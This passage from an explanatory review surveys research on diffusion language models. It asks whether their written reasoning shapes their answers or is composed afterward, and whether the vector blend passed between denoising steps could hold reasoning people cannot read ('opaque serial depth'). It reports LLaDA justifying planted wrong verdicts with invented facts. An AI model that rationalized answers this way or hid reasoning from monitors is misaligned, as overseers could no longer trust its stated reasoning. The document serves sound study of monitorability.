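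The researchers can also use the same template in reverse, filling in the answer first and having the model write reasoning that leads to it. They tried this on 1,419 training problems that LLaDA had got wrong, and GPT-4o judged 43% of the resulting explanations correct. In one failure, on a problem about the cheapest way to buy flour, the filled-in answer was 50. LLaDA calculated 4 × 10 = 40 and then concluded that the answer was 50.

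Training the base version of LLaDA on explanations it had written around given answers raised its GSM8K score by 14.9 points, compared with 13.4 points for explanations written by people. So an argument can be sound and useful even if its conclusion was fixed before it was written, and a reader can't recognise post-hoc reasoning by its quality.

### A total of 48

LLaDA sometimes writes its answer before the working, without being asked to. In one of Horvitz and colleagues' problems, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that, so the correct total is $64. LLaDA could fill the 128 positions of its canvas in any order. By step 10 it had committed "Solution: 48" at the end, and by step 20 it had added "$30 + $18 = 48" in front of that.

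The lines above then had to produce $30 and $18. LLaDA wrote that the eight full-price glasses cost 6 × $5 = $30, that 60% of $5 is $3.60, and that the eight cheaper glasses cost 5 × $3.60 = $18. Based on the log, LLaDA seems to have chosen these numbers to fit a total it could no longer change, though in the finished reply they look like several careless mistakes.

Horvitz and colleagues compared different block lengths on 500 GSM8K problems. The table gives the average step at which the answer appeared on the canvas, out of 128, and the percentage of problems solved:

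| Block length | LLaDA, answer step | LLaDA, solved | Dream, answer step | Dream, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left to right) | 84.3 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 76.4 |
| 32 | 82.8 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| 128 (any order) | 16.9 | 53.4 | 18.7 | 34.2 |

When the samplers could fill the canvas in any order, the answers appeared much earlier and were more often wrong. The replies were also shorter. Dream wrote 24 tokens on average, compared with 103 when it filled the canvas in blocks of 32 tokens, so it must often have written little besides the answer. The fall in accuracy therefore can't be attributed to the order alone.

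### Answer first, by request

In these experiments the early answers were a side effect of the sampler. Yu and colleagues instead told models to write the answer above the reasoning. Unlike an autoregressive model, a diffusion model could still fill in the reasoning first and then the answer above it.

Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model, lost up to about 67% of its accuracy in relative terms. Dream, which started from Qwen's weights, lost up to about 46%. LLaDA lost at most 17%, and only a few per cent on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues call this stability "order robustness" and attribute it to LLaDA working out the reasoning before it commits to an answer.

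LLaDA's two GSM8K scores may be close partly because it often answered before reasoning under both instructions. It solved only about 55% of the problems under either instruction, using a single block of 256 positions. Horvitz and colleagues found that without shorter blocks, LLaDA tends to commit to its answer early, even when the answer belongs at the end.

Yu and colleagues' own test, ReasonOrderQA, gives more detail. Each of its 1,000 problems hides a few numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 7", and asks for the result of a formula. There are four levels of difficulty, and the harder levels also tend to use larger numbers. The table shows when LLaDA had committed the whole answer, out of 256 steps, after an instruction to answer first:

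| Formula | Most confident tokens first | Forced left to right | Correct, most confident first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | Step 10.1 | Step 10.0 | 99% |
| X + Y − Z | Step 12.8 | Step 10.1 | About 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | Step 63.1 | Step 11.9 | About 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | Step 203.1 | Step 13.4 | 1 of 109 problems |

The confidence-based sampler produces this delay automatically. LLaDA's average confidence in the answer tokens was about 0.99 on the simple sums but 0.55 on the nested formulas, so on the formulas the sampler filled other positions first. On the hardest level, it filled in the answer only after most of the canvas was full, and all but one of the answers were still wrong, so the delay does not show that the model was solving the problem. The one correct answer came notably earlier than the wrong ones.

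The third level is better evidence for useful reasoning. LLaDA's predictions soon contained nearly all the hidden numbers, and the share of correct answers kept rising afterwards, from about 25% at step 20 to about 35%. This fits a process that finds the numbers first and then calculates with them. But Yu and colleagues didn't change any of the numbers during the run to see whether the answer would change too.

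They tested how much the free choice of order contributes by making LLaDA fill the same canvas strictly from left to right. With the answer at the top, LLaDA then solved 47.2% of all ReasonOrderQA problems, compared with 57.3% when it could choose the order and 29.4% for Qwen. Choosing the order therefore added about ten points, but LLaDA was well ahead of Qwen even without it. One possible reason is that LLaDA processes more than 200 blank positions along with the answer. These could serve as working space in the same forward pass, as filler tokens seem to do for autoregressive models.

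A longer canvas made it harder for LLaDA to find the easy parts first. Its predictions contained nearly all the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps, depending on the level, when the canvas had 64 positions, but this took 20 to 87 steps with 256 positions. Harder problems need a longer canvas for reasoning, but the added length may weaken the easy-first ordering that makes the reasoning useful.

### Settled after one or two passes

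Kim and Choi measured both clocks in LaViDa, a masked diffusion model that answers questions about images. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks and a canvas of 128 positions, which LaViDa filled in 64 steps. They also recorded how much of the area for the reasoning was still blank when the answer stabilised. Steps count from 0:

| Benchmark | Block length | Answer stabilised | Answer committed | Reasoning area still blank at stabilisation |
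|---|---|---|---|---|
| M³CoT | 128 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 98.1% |
| ScienceQA | 128 | 1.9 | 12.1 | 96.2% |
| V*Bench | 128 | 6.4 | 23.7 | 89.4% |
| V*Bench | 8 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 1.7% |

On M³CoT, a test that is supposed to need several steps of reasoning, LaViDa's answer had typically settled by the first or second forward pass, when the model had written almost none of the text that appears as reasoning in the finished reply. LaViDa got 71.5% of these questions right, too many for its early answers to have been guesses.

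The last two rows come from the same model and the same questions. Shorter blocks reduced the blank share from 89.4% to 1.7%, but this doesn't mean that LaViDa now needed its reasoning to find the answer. With blocks of eight positions, the log contains no candidate for the answer until the sampler reaches the answer's block, usually near the end, so a prediction that the network could have made in the first pass would look late. The decoding schedule determines both when researchers can observe the answer and what text the network can use to predict it.

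The accuracy figures help to separate these two effects. Among replies with a recognisable answer, 41.9% were correct with one large block and 43.4% with short blocks. Having nearly all the reasoning in place before the answer made little difference, at least on a benchmark where LaViDa did poorly either way. The short blocks left 8.4% of replies without a recognisable answer, so overall accuracy fell slightly.

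Kim and Choi found that answers stabilised early whether they were right or wrong. On M³CoT, 98.5% of the reasoning area was still blank when right answers stabilised, and 97.1% when wrong ones did. This seems to conflict with the wrong GSM8K answers that kept changing until late. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model that can't solve a word problem has many plausible numbers to choose from, while a multiple-choice question offers only a few letters. Either way, early stabilisation isn't a reliable sign that an answer is correct.

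They also measured how much the picture influenced the text at each step, by comparing the predicted probabilities with and without it. In LaViDa, the influence was strongest in the first few steps, at about the time the answer settled. In Nemotron, a diffusion model from Nvidia, the influence peaked at around step 25 to 31, after the answer had settled by step 11 to 15 on average. The picture may still have determined Nemotron's answer, since the peak doesn't show when the influence began.

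### Left to right on hard problems

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Surface Reasoning* that diffusion models generate in parallel only when they can produce the result directly, and revert to roughly left-to-right generation when they can't. They studied two diffusion models that developers had trained further for reasoning. Given x² + 2x + 1 = 0, a model may write the formula for the discriminant and the solution x = −1 within a few steps of each other, then fill in the text between them. On simple problems, more than 47% of answers appeared in the first 30% of steps. On complex problems, answers appeared later, and the models generated text in an order closer to that on the page.

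Chen and colleagues call the early answers "superficial" parallel reasoning. An early answer isn't enough to show that the reasoning is superficial, because a network with dozens of layers could solve such an equation in a single pass.

To measure order across a whole reply, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a statistic called Kendall's τ in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. It compares every pair of tokens:

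τ = (pairs committed in reading order − pairs committed in reverse order) / all pairs

τ is 1 when the model writes strictly left to right. Pairs that the sampler commits in the same step are tied, and count as neither in reading order nor reversed. In the four-step run of the apple problem shown earlier, 30 of the 66 pairs are in reading order, 24 are reversed and 12 are tied, so τ is (30 − 24)/66, or about 0.09.

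Zhong and colleagues applied this to LLaDA2-flash, a model with 100 billion parameters, on 58 benchmarks. Within blocks, τ was above 0.8 for mathematics, reasoning and code, and lower for language understanding. This fits Chen and colleagues' account, although the benchmarks compare different kinds of task rather than easy and hard versions of the same task. LLaDA2-flash also started from an autoregressive model, which may partly explain the high τ values.

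A high τ doesn't mean that the reasoning came before the answer. If the sampler commits the last of 128 tokens first and then writes the other 127 from left to right, τ is still 0.97. In the apple run, by contrast, τ is close to zero even though the answer was among the last tokens committed. Zhong and colleagues found that the order tends to break down at particular points, including the transition from the reasoning to the final answer, so the average can hide the exception that matters most here.

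On Sudoku, the diffusion models filled the easier cells first, wherever they were in the grid. The same tendency could produce left-to-right order in mathematics. Before "3 × 4 = 12" is filled in, the network may assign substantial probability to several possible answers. Once it is filled in, a single subtraction determines the answer. A sampler that fills in the most confident predictions first will then often follow the order of a written solution, since each line makes the next one easier to predict.

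### The limits of a log

The stabilisation time limits how much computation can have gone into choosing the answer. If LaViDa's answer settled in the second forward pass, the model used at most two passes to choose it, and text added to the reply later played no part in the choice. This is good evidence of post-hoc reasoning, but the model may still have inferred the answer within those two passes.

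An answer could settle late because it depends on the reasoning before it. It could also settle late because the sampler hadn't reached the right block, or because the model couldn't determine where to put the answer or couldn't solve the problem. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to intervene in the run, for example by keeping the answer positions blank until the reasoning is complete.

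The two clocks also depend on committed tokens being permanent. DiffusionGemma can overwrite an answer while its canvas is open, so an answer's first appearance doesn't show that the model has settled on it.

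## Does a diffusion model's answer depend on its written reasoning?

A log of denoising steps may show that a model committed to its answer before its reasoning, but not whether the answer would have changed if the reasoning had come first. To test this, researchers have delayed answers, inserted wrong ones into the canvas and replaced the reasoning around them. Making a model reason first improved its answers in some of these experiments and made them much worse in others.

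### A moving window

The simplest intervention limits which blanks the sampler may fill. Yeom and colleagues let LLaDA predict the whole canvas as usual, but the sampler could commit a token at position i only if

i < f + w

where f is the left-most blank and w is the width of a window, normally 16 positions. In the apple problem, with a window of four, the sampler couldn't commit the 10 in position 11 until the left-most blank was position 8. By then the canvas would already contain "3 × 4 = 12, 12".

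They compared this rule with unrestricted order on 1,069 GSM8K questions:

| Instruction | Any order | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Finish with "The answer is X" | 76.9% | 82.5% |
| The same, plus "Let's think step by step" | 74.3% | 83.2% |

Without the window, asking LLaDA to think step by step made it slightly less accurate. It also raised the share of replies in which the answer came before at least half of the reasoning, from 15.9% to 24.5%. Under the shorter instruction, the window corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers that came this early, but only 16.4% of the other wrong answers.

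An early answer can also waste space, as Yeom and colleagues found on MATH problems. The table shows how much of the reasoning the models committed after the answer when they could use any order, and how many points the window added:

| Model | Canvas length | Reasoning committed after the answer | Gain from the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 256 | 80% | 9.3 |
| LLaDA | 512 | 77% | 8.1 |
| LLaDA | 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 |
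| Dream | 256 | 2% | 3.2 |
| Dream | 512 | 2% | 2.4 |
| Dream | 1,024 | 1% | 5.3 |

On short canvases, LLaDA filled most of the canvas with text that could no longer affect the answer. The window moved that text ahead of the answer, and accuracy rose. On the longest canvas, there was almost no such text to move. For Dream, 54 replies that filled the whole canvas and were all wrong account for much of the last figure. Without them, the gain is 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

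Answering later didn't steadily improve accuracy, though. Varying the window from 1 to 128 positions changed when LLaDA answered, but accuracy stayed similar. On two programming tests the window made no measurable difference, perhaps because the body of a function is itself the answer, so the answer can't come after it.

### Delaying one token

The window changes the order of the whole reply, so Yeom and colleagues also ran a test that delayed only the answer. They turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions, taking the three wrong options from answers of similar size to other questions. The canvas had 280 blanks for reasoning, then the words "Final answer:" and one blank for A, B, C or D. The sampler could not fill that last blank until step 140, about halfway through the run.

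Blocking any position might change accuracy by itself, because the sampler then chooses other tokens and later predictions start from a different canvas. To control for this, the researchers ran each question a third time, blocking one reasoning token until step 140 instead. They picked the token that the model would normally have committed at almost the same time as the answer.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Answer delay minus reasoning delay |
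|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 points |
| Dream | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 13.9 points |

LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA with further training on preferences between replies. In all three models, delaying the answer helped more than delaying a reasoning token, even though the reasoning delay overrode the sampler's choices more often. This is causal evidence that an answer can benefit from text written before it. However, the reasoning token used for comparison might have been an unimportant word, so a stricter control would delay another influential token, such as an intermediate total.

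The delay, which gave LLaDA half a canvas of reasoning before it answered, changed its answer on only 7.2% of the questions. It turned 4.5% from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong, and the rest went from one wrong option to another. Without the delay, LLaDA typically committed to an answer letter 2% of the way through the run, so it must have got most of its correct answers from a handful of forward passes. The multiple-choice options may have made this easier, since a rough estimate can sometimes rule out options that are answers to other questions. The delay changed Dream's answer on 24.7% of the questions.

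These gains may not carry over to free-form answers, because the reserved blank seems to make models answer early. Dream committed to its letter 0.7% of the way through the run, compared with 42% for its answers to free-form MATH problems. For LLaDA, the figures were 2% and 23%. The tasks also differed, so the format may not be the only cause, but the test measures how much answering early hurts in a setting where models answer unusually early. A reserved blank isn't always harmful. When Horvitz and colleagues used one with blocks of 32 positions, which kept the answer late, LLaDA's GSM8K score rose from 76.6% to 79.4%.

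Dream's 13.9 points are also hard to compare with the other two results. Yeom and colleagues couldn't explain why Dream scored only 55.3% without a delay, even though it had scored higher than LLaDA on MATH.

### Justify first, then judge

In fact-checking, a delay had the opposite effect. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave LLaDA real claims from the web together with evidence about them. The model had to output a verdict, "True" or "False", and a short justification. Devasier then kept the verdict blank until the model had filled a given share of the output:

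| Share of the output filled before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The shortest delay probably did no harm because the sampler was mostly filling in brackets and field names during it. After that, LLaDA often ranked the right verdict first and then switched to another as the justification grew. Devasier calls this "refinement drift".

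With the longest delay, LLaDA scored hardly any better than a model that answered "False" every time. Such a model would have scored about 71%, the share of false claims implied by Devasier's separate scores for true and false claims in a later test.

Devasier ran each setting once, on one model. Repeating the runs would have produced identical text, because the sampler always took the most probable token, and a loss of 14 points is too large to be explained by the choice of claims. The layout is a more serious concern. Without a delay, LLaDA got exactly the same score as when the verdict came above the justification, so Devasier probably used that layout for the delays as well. If so, LLaDA was writing its justification below a blank space left for the verdict. When Devasier asked for the justification first but didn't enforce the order, LLaDA scored 89.0% and still settled on its verdict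 within the first few steps.

Devasier also placed a wrong verdict on the canvas and had LLaDA fill in the justification. According to another language model acting as judge, LLaDA justified the correct verdict anyway in 44% of cases and the wrong one in 56%. The justifications for the wrong verdict contained faulty logic in 37% of all cases and invented facts in 13%. For example, one true claim was that Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court after her confirmation on October 26, 2020. Given the verdict "False", LLaDA wrote that the real date was September 26, though the evidence contained no dates.

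In the reverse test, Devasier kept these justifications, blanked out words that gave away the verdict, such as "refuted", and asked LLaDA for the verdict alone. LLaDA's accuracy was 57.3% with these justifications and 97.1% with those from the human fact-checkers who had compiled the data. Devasier concludes that the verdict depends strongly on the quality of the justification.

The 57.3% score needs careful interpretation because 44% of the "corrupted" justifications actually supported the right verdict. A model that always followed the justification would have scored about 44%, and one that ignored it should have stayed near 86%. LLaDA scored in between, following 85.6% of the justifications that argued against a claim but only 26.6% of those that argued for one. Words like "hoax" and "satire" had survived the blanking in the opposing texts, whereas the supporting texts had lost most of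 their clear signals. The human justifications are also unusually good hints, because the people who wrote them already knew the verdict.

The test therefore shows that a justification can affect LLaDA's verdict, but in an ordinary run LLaDA usually settles on the verdict before it has generated any justification.

### Old reasoning and new evidence

In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) tested how much a model's own half-finished reasoning constrains its answer. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require linking two facts, and three models: Dream, LLaDA and LLaDA's successor, iLLaDA. The models started without the facts. At step 20 of 32, the researchers inserted the relevant sentences into a reserved space on the canvas. At step 24, they erased either the answer alone or both the answer and the reasoning, and let the model fill the blanks again.

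The models' old reasoning made their answers less responsive to new evidence, whether true or false. On 150 multiple-choice questions, models given new evidence got 55.6% right when they rewrote only the answer and 96.7% when they also rewrote the reasoning. The second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain, because full rewrites scored only 33.6% when the models were instead told that no evidence was available. When the new evidence contained a planted falsehood, the models adopted it in 90.0% of full rewrites.

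On 100 questions with free-form answers, the models differed sharply. The table shows the percentage of exact matches with the correct answer:

| Model | Answer erased | Answer and reasoning erased | Fresh start with the evidence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 65 | 66 | 64 |
| LLaDA | 8 | 54 | 57 |
| iLLaDA | 4 | 67 | 70 |

LLaDA and iLLaDA could use the evidence when they started afresh, but almost never when their old reasoning was still there. Dream used the evidence equally well in all three conditions, so its answers to these questions hardly depended on the reasoning it had already written.

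The reasoning might have kept the answer from changing merely by mentioning it. To check this, Liao and Li copied reasoning between two runs on the same multiple-choice question, one with correct evidence and one with false evidence. Reasoning from the run with false evidence lowered accuracy in the other run from 70.4% to 54.0%, and reasoning from the run with correct evidence raised accuracy in the other from 29.1% to 48.2%. If individual words caused these shifts, the same tokens in shuffled order should have worked about as well. Instead, shuffled reasoning left the answers about ten points closer to the run's own evidence than the run's own reasoning did.

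So the order of the text matters, although shuffling also makes the text less fluent, and the model may be less influenced by gibberish. The influence was also spread widely across the text. In a smaller test on two of the models, accuracy was 70% after erasing the answer and the most influential 75% of the reasoning tokens, and 99% after erasing everything.

On arithmetic problems with eight linked steps, keeping its old reasoning helped Dream when it had built that reasoning on correct evidence, and hurt when it had not. Dream scored 64% if it received the evidence early in the run and kept its reasoning, but 26% if it received the evidence late and kept its reasoning. When it had to rewrite its reasoning, it scored 38% in both cases.

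This goes some way towards reconciling the multiple-choice test with the fact-checking one. In both, the effect of a delay on accuracy is

change = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

For LLaDA on the multiple-choice questions, that was 4.5 − 1.2 = 3.3 points. In fact-checking, the justifications spoiled more verdicts than they corrected. Both results are evidence that the answer depends on the written text, which was better than the model's early choice in the first case and worse in the second.

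### "Therefore" comes last

A model that can fill in text in any order can also put off difficult choices in its reasoning. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the words LLaDA postponed on MATH problems were often connectives such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since". In left-to-right writing, entropy is high at such a word because several continuations are usually still possible. By the time LLaDA filled the word in, the entropy had dropped sharply. Ni and colleagues argue that the model was then only joining up text that was already there, no longer choosing a direction.

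If the model fills in "therefore" after generating the sentence that follows it, the word can't have led to that sentence. But the drop in entropy is weaker evidence than it may seem, because almost any word is easier to guess once the words on both sides are known. The drop doesn't show whether the conclusion came before the reasons for it.

Ni and colleagues also argued that the model misses some solutions when it skips these choices. They measured Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. With a single attempt, free order often did at least as well as left-to-right order. With many attempts, left-to-right order did better. After 1,024 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, LLaDA had solved 21.3% of the problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order.

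Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, trace most of this gap to the sampler. The usual rule draws a random token for every blank and then keeps the draw with the highest probability. An unusual choice survives only if no other blank happens to produce a more probable token. In a simplified model where every position has the same probabilities and the leading token has probability c, the chance of keeping any other token with m blanks left is

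(1 − c)ᵐ

With c = 0.1 and 128 blanks, the sampler draws a token other than the most probable one 90% of the time at any given position, but keeps such a token only about once in 700,000 steps. LLaDA behaved similarly. Even at a setting meant to produce varied text, only 0.7% of the tokens it kept weren't the most probable token for their position.

Jeon and colleagues tried a rule that picks the most certain position first and then draws a token for it. At the same setting, the share rose to 37.6%. This rule also leaves uncertain words until late, yet its Pass@k was about the same as for left-to-right writing on both LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5. Leaving uncertain words until late therefore doesn't seem to be why LLaDA lost solutions. This result doesn't affect the finding that LLaDA often fills in its connectives late.

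### Steps that the answer needs

Devasier suggests that written reasoning might help in mathematics, where an intermediate step can be a logical prerequisite for the answer, but hurt in fact-checking, where the justification may only put into words a judgement the model has already made. Writing the justification would then add chances for error without adding information.

This fits the two delay experiments, but they differ in more than the task. Yeom and colleagues gave LLaDA 280 positions for reasoning. Devasier gave it about 48 for the justification, because longer justifications tended to reveal the verdict. Delaying the answer until halfway therefore gave LLaDA well over a hundred tokens of reasoning in Yeom's experiment and about 30 tokens, some of them formatting, in Devasier's. Short justifications might be harmful in mathematics too.

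Long addition is a cleaner test because it is clear which steps depend on which. In 2471 + 3529, the last column produces a carry. The two middle columns each add up to 9, so they pass it on, and the sum is 6000. If the second number were 3528, there would be no carry and the sum would be 5999. The first digit therefore depends on the last column, and a model that uses only nearby columns can't determine it.

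Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, gave the base version of LLaDA 200 additions in which a carry, or the lack of one, had to pass through 28 columns. With the usual confidence-based order, it got 8.5% of them wrong. Some errors were digits that were off by one, filled in with high confidence while the intermediate columns were still blank. When the sampler filled in the digits from right to left, so that each one came after the digits it depended on, the model made no mistakes.

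They learned more about these errors by training small models from scratch. One training method, PUMA, concentrates on the partly filled canvases that a confidence-based sampler tends to produce. In 751 test cases, a model trained this way committed the digit at the far end of the chain before any digit within it. In all of these cases it answered without the prerequisite, choosing the digit that a guess from that one column would give. This shortcut was right in 441 cases and wrong in 310.

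But a written step isn't necessary just because later steps depend on it. Kim and No also trained a model on nested expressions, such as the larger of 7 and (the smaller of 2 and 5), where it had to write down the value of every part. Filling in the inner values first gave the same accuracy as the confidence-based order, 99.6% on the deepest expressions seen in training and 33.0% one level deeper. The model may have worked out the inner values in its activations, or the confidence-based order may already have put them first often enough.

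On mazes with very long corridors, a model trained in the standard way scored 100% when it eliminated dead ends first, compared with 93% when it didn't. On mazes with shorter corridors, it did slightly worse with that order. The steps seem to matter most when the answer depends on something too distant for the network to handle in a single pass. This claim is narrower than Devasier's, and it fits LLaDA's quick success on the multiple-choice questions, most of which need only a few short calculations.

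An experiment on DiffusionGemma, described in a forum post, compared easy and hard problems. The researchers replaced part of the model's reasoning with random tokens and counted how often the answer changed. DiffusionGemma can overwrite its canvas, so they put the random tokens back at every step. As a baseline, they held the model's own reasoning in place in the same way. The problems included trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, difficult arithmetic and chains in which each result feeds into the next.

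On harder problems, random tokens changed the answer more often, and the answer normally settled later. The answer became certain before the model had finished the reasoning on problems where the reasoning mattered little, but stayed uncertain until the reasoning had settled on problems where it mattered a lot. Boppana and colleagues found a similar link with difficulty in R1, an autoregressive model.

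The experiment was small, and language models rated the difficulty of the problems. Random tokens remove information, but they can also confuse a model that would have managed with blanks, and that confusion alone may disrupt answers to hard problems more easily. The timing evidence avoids this problem because it comes from undisturbed runs. On the hard problems, DiffusionGemma's answer both settled late and changed when the reasoning was damaged, as one would expect if the model was using what it wrote.

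## What does a diffusion language model compute between denoising steps?

LLaDA passes only tokens from one denoising step to the next, so a log of those tokens contains everything the next step receives. DiffusionGemma also passes on a vector for every position, and these vectors could hold reasoning that never appears in the tokens. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of the information in these vectors people can read, and how DiffusionGemma uses it.

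### A weighted average of words

At the end of step t, the network has a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. DiffusionGemma divides these scores by a temperature τ, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the run and so gives the leading tokens more and more weight. It then computes

S_t = softmax(scores_t / τ_t) × W_E

where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities and W_E is the table of token vectors. Each row of S_t is the blend of token vectors at one position, like the mix of "12" and "10" described earlier, and researchers call the method self-conditioning. A small extra network transforms S_t and adds the result to the vectors of the tokens on the canvas, and the next forward pass starts from the sum.

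The blend matters most at positions where the model is uncertain. The sampler fills those positions on the canvas with random tokens, so only S_t can preserve what the network had computed about them.

### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a way to measure how much room a model has for hidden reasoning. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and count the operations on the longest path between two states that people can read. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n levels of these operations, so adding four numbers takes two. A toy network with one input, two layers of four neurons each and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

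Formally, the depth is measured on the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and isn't enormously larger than the network. Without the size limit, any function would count as shallow because a giant lookup table could compute it. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds.

In an autoregressive model, the path ends at every token, because people can read the token. In DiffusionGemma, it depends on whether the blend counts as readable:

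| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, blend readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, blend unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

If the blend is unreadable, the path runs through every denoising step. The last row uses the maximum of 48 steps, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make its depth roughly seven to ten times that of Gemma 4. The ratios are also rough because the software counts a sorting operation that doesn't add to the real depth.

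A large depth makes long hidden computation possible, but it doesn't show whether DiffusionGemma does such computation or whether the blend is readable.

### Eight tokens, or one

To answer the second question, Engels and colleagues removed most of the blend. At every position and step, they kept the probabilities of the k most probable tokens and spread the rest evenly over the remaining vocabulary. Suppose position 11 in the apple problem has "10" at 55%, "12" at 35%, "7" at 6% and thousands of other tokens sharing the last 4%. With k = 3, the next step would still receive the three numbers with their original probabilities, but the last 4% would be split equally among the other tokens.

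On tests of programming, competition mathematics and expert-level science, DiffusionGemma did as well with k = 8 as with the full blend. It also did as well with only the tokens whose probability was above 3%. So a short list of tokens contains everything in the blend that matters for these tests.

The listed tokens may be readable words but still encode something people can't follow. To check this, the team compared them with the finished replies to 800 real user prompts. They counted a token as explained if it matched a final token at the same position or up to ten positions away, or if it was among the 50 nearest neighbours of one of those final tokens. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the tokens above the 3% threshold were explained. Many of the top eight tokens were unexplained, especially late in the run. By then the model usually assigns almost all the probability to one token,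 and the other seven are probably noise, although the researchers can't rule out that they carry information.

These criteria are generous, since up to 1,071 different tokens can count as a match, nearly always including a comma. A matching token could also be part of a calculation rather than only a guess. If "12" appeared at position 11 in the apple problem, it would count as explained because the finished reply has a "12" nearby, but it might also be the product the network was about to subtract from. The comparison is good evidence that the blend is legible, but much weaker evidence that no reasoning happens in it.

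*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It judges a model by its architecture and training method instead of its results, so that the model can be classified before it is trained. A state counts as readable only if it consists of tokens whose meaning comes from training on material that people can understand. Mixtures of tokens don't qualify, because a sum of several token vectors has no clear equivalent in language. DiffusionGemma's blend is one of these mixtures, so this rule seems to favour the figure of 28.6, however legible the blend turns out to be. For scale, the paper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth.

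The experiment describes DiffusionGemma as it is now, whereas the rule is about what an architecture would allow after further training. Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning on final answers could make the blend much harder to read.

A follow-up study, described in a forum post, reduced the blend further. When the researchers kept very few tokens, DiffusionGemma often got stuck repeating the same token and never reached an answer. They suspected the sampler was the cause, so they doubled the maximum number of steps to 96, raised the temperature and made the sampler accept fewer tokens at a time. With these settings, performance largely held up even with a single token per position. This suggests that DiffusionGemma doesn't need several candidates at once on ordinary problems. But the extra steps may have made up for some of the lost information by giving the model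 more chances to write intermediate results on the canvas.

### What a second model can infer

Engels and colleagues also tested whether the finished text gives a useful account of how DiffusionGemma solved a problem. In one kind of test, every known solution to the problem uses one of a few theorems, and the researchers use a second model to check the text for evidence of them. In another, they add a hint to the question and use the second model to try to infer how the hint changed the reasoning.

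DiffusionGemma's text was shorter than Gemma 4's but about as informative. However, the replies spanned many canvases, which DiffusionGemma generates one after another, so this result is weak evidence about what happens within one canvas, where the model can generate tokens in any order.

### From 12 to 9 to 8

The team then followed individual runs step by step. In one, they asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. The leading answer changed twice:

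| Denoising step | Leading answer | State of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 or a single digit, about equally likely | Two versions of the text compete |
| 4 | 9, with moderate confidence | Reasoning still incomplete |
| 7 | 8, with high confidence | Square roots of 400 and 800 worked out |

There are eight perfect squares from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784. Gemma 4 had to leave a wrong answer at the top of its reply in a similar test, but DiffusionGemma replaced its wrong answer.

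The answer seems to have followed from the reasoning below it. However, 400 is itself a square, so 9 is the right count if 400 is included, and the last correction may have been a decision about whether to include it rather than a new count. Engels and colleagues observed the run without changing anything in it, so they can't say whether the answer would have stayed at 9 if the square roots had been missing. In other runs, DiffusionGemma settled on an early answer and kept it, particularly when a correction would have shifted the rest of the text by one position.

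Such a shift explains the competition in step 3. "12" takes one more position than "9", so every later word has two possible places, and the model gave both versions about the same probability. The team calls this sequence smearing and compares it to beam search, in which a program keeps several partial texts and drops the worse ones. The two versions here differed mainly in spacing. The researchers suspected that DiffusionGemma might also hold two texts with quite different meanings, but they found no convincing example.

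DiffusionGemma can also smear a single word across positions. While describing a function that checks brackets, it gave "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions before settling on where to put it. This didn't happen with a Collatz sequence, where an even number is halved and an odd number is tripled and increased by one. There, the model couldn't guess more than one number ahead. This small observation fits step-by-step computation better than the square-number run does, since the model needed each number before it could guess the next.

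### Deciding the length before the content

DiffusionGemma also estimates how long its reply will be before it has chosen the words. Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it gave nearly all the probability beyond position 55 to padding after a single step, and the finished reply had 50 tokens. If pᵢ is the probability of padding at position i, the expected length is

E(length) = Σ (1 − pᵢ)

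For example, if the model gives padding a 0% chance at each of the first 48 positions, 50% at each of the next four, and 100% after that, the expected length is 48 + 4 × 0.5 = 50. The estimate tracked the final length closely when the researchers asked for different numbers of sentences. So the first forward pass computes a property of the whole reply, but it could do this with only a rough estimate of how long two sentences usually are.

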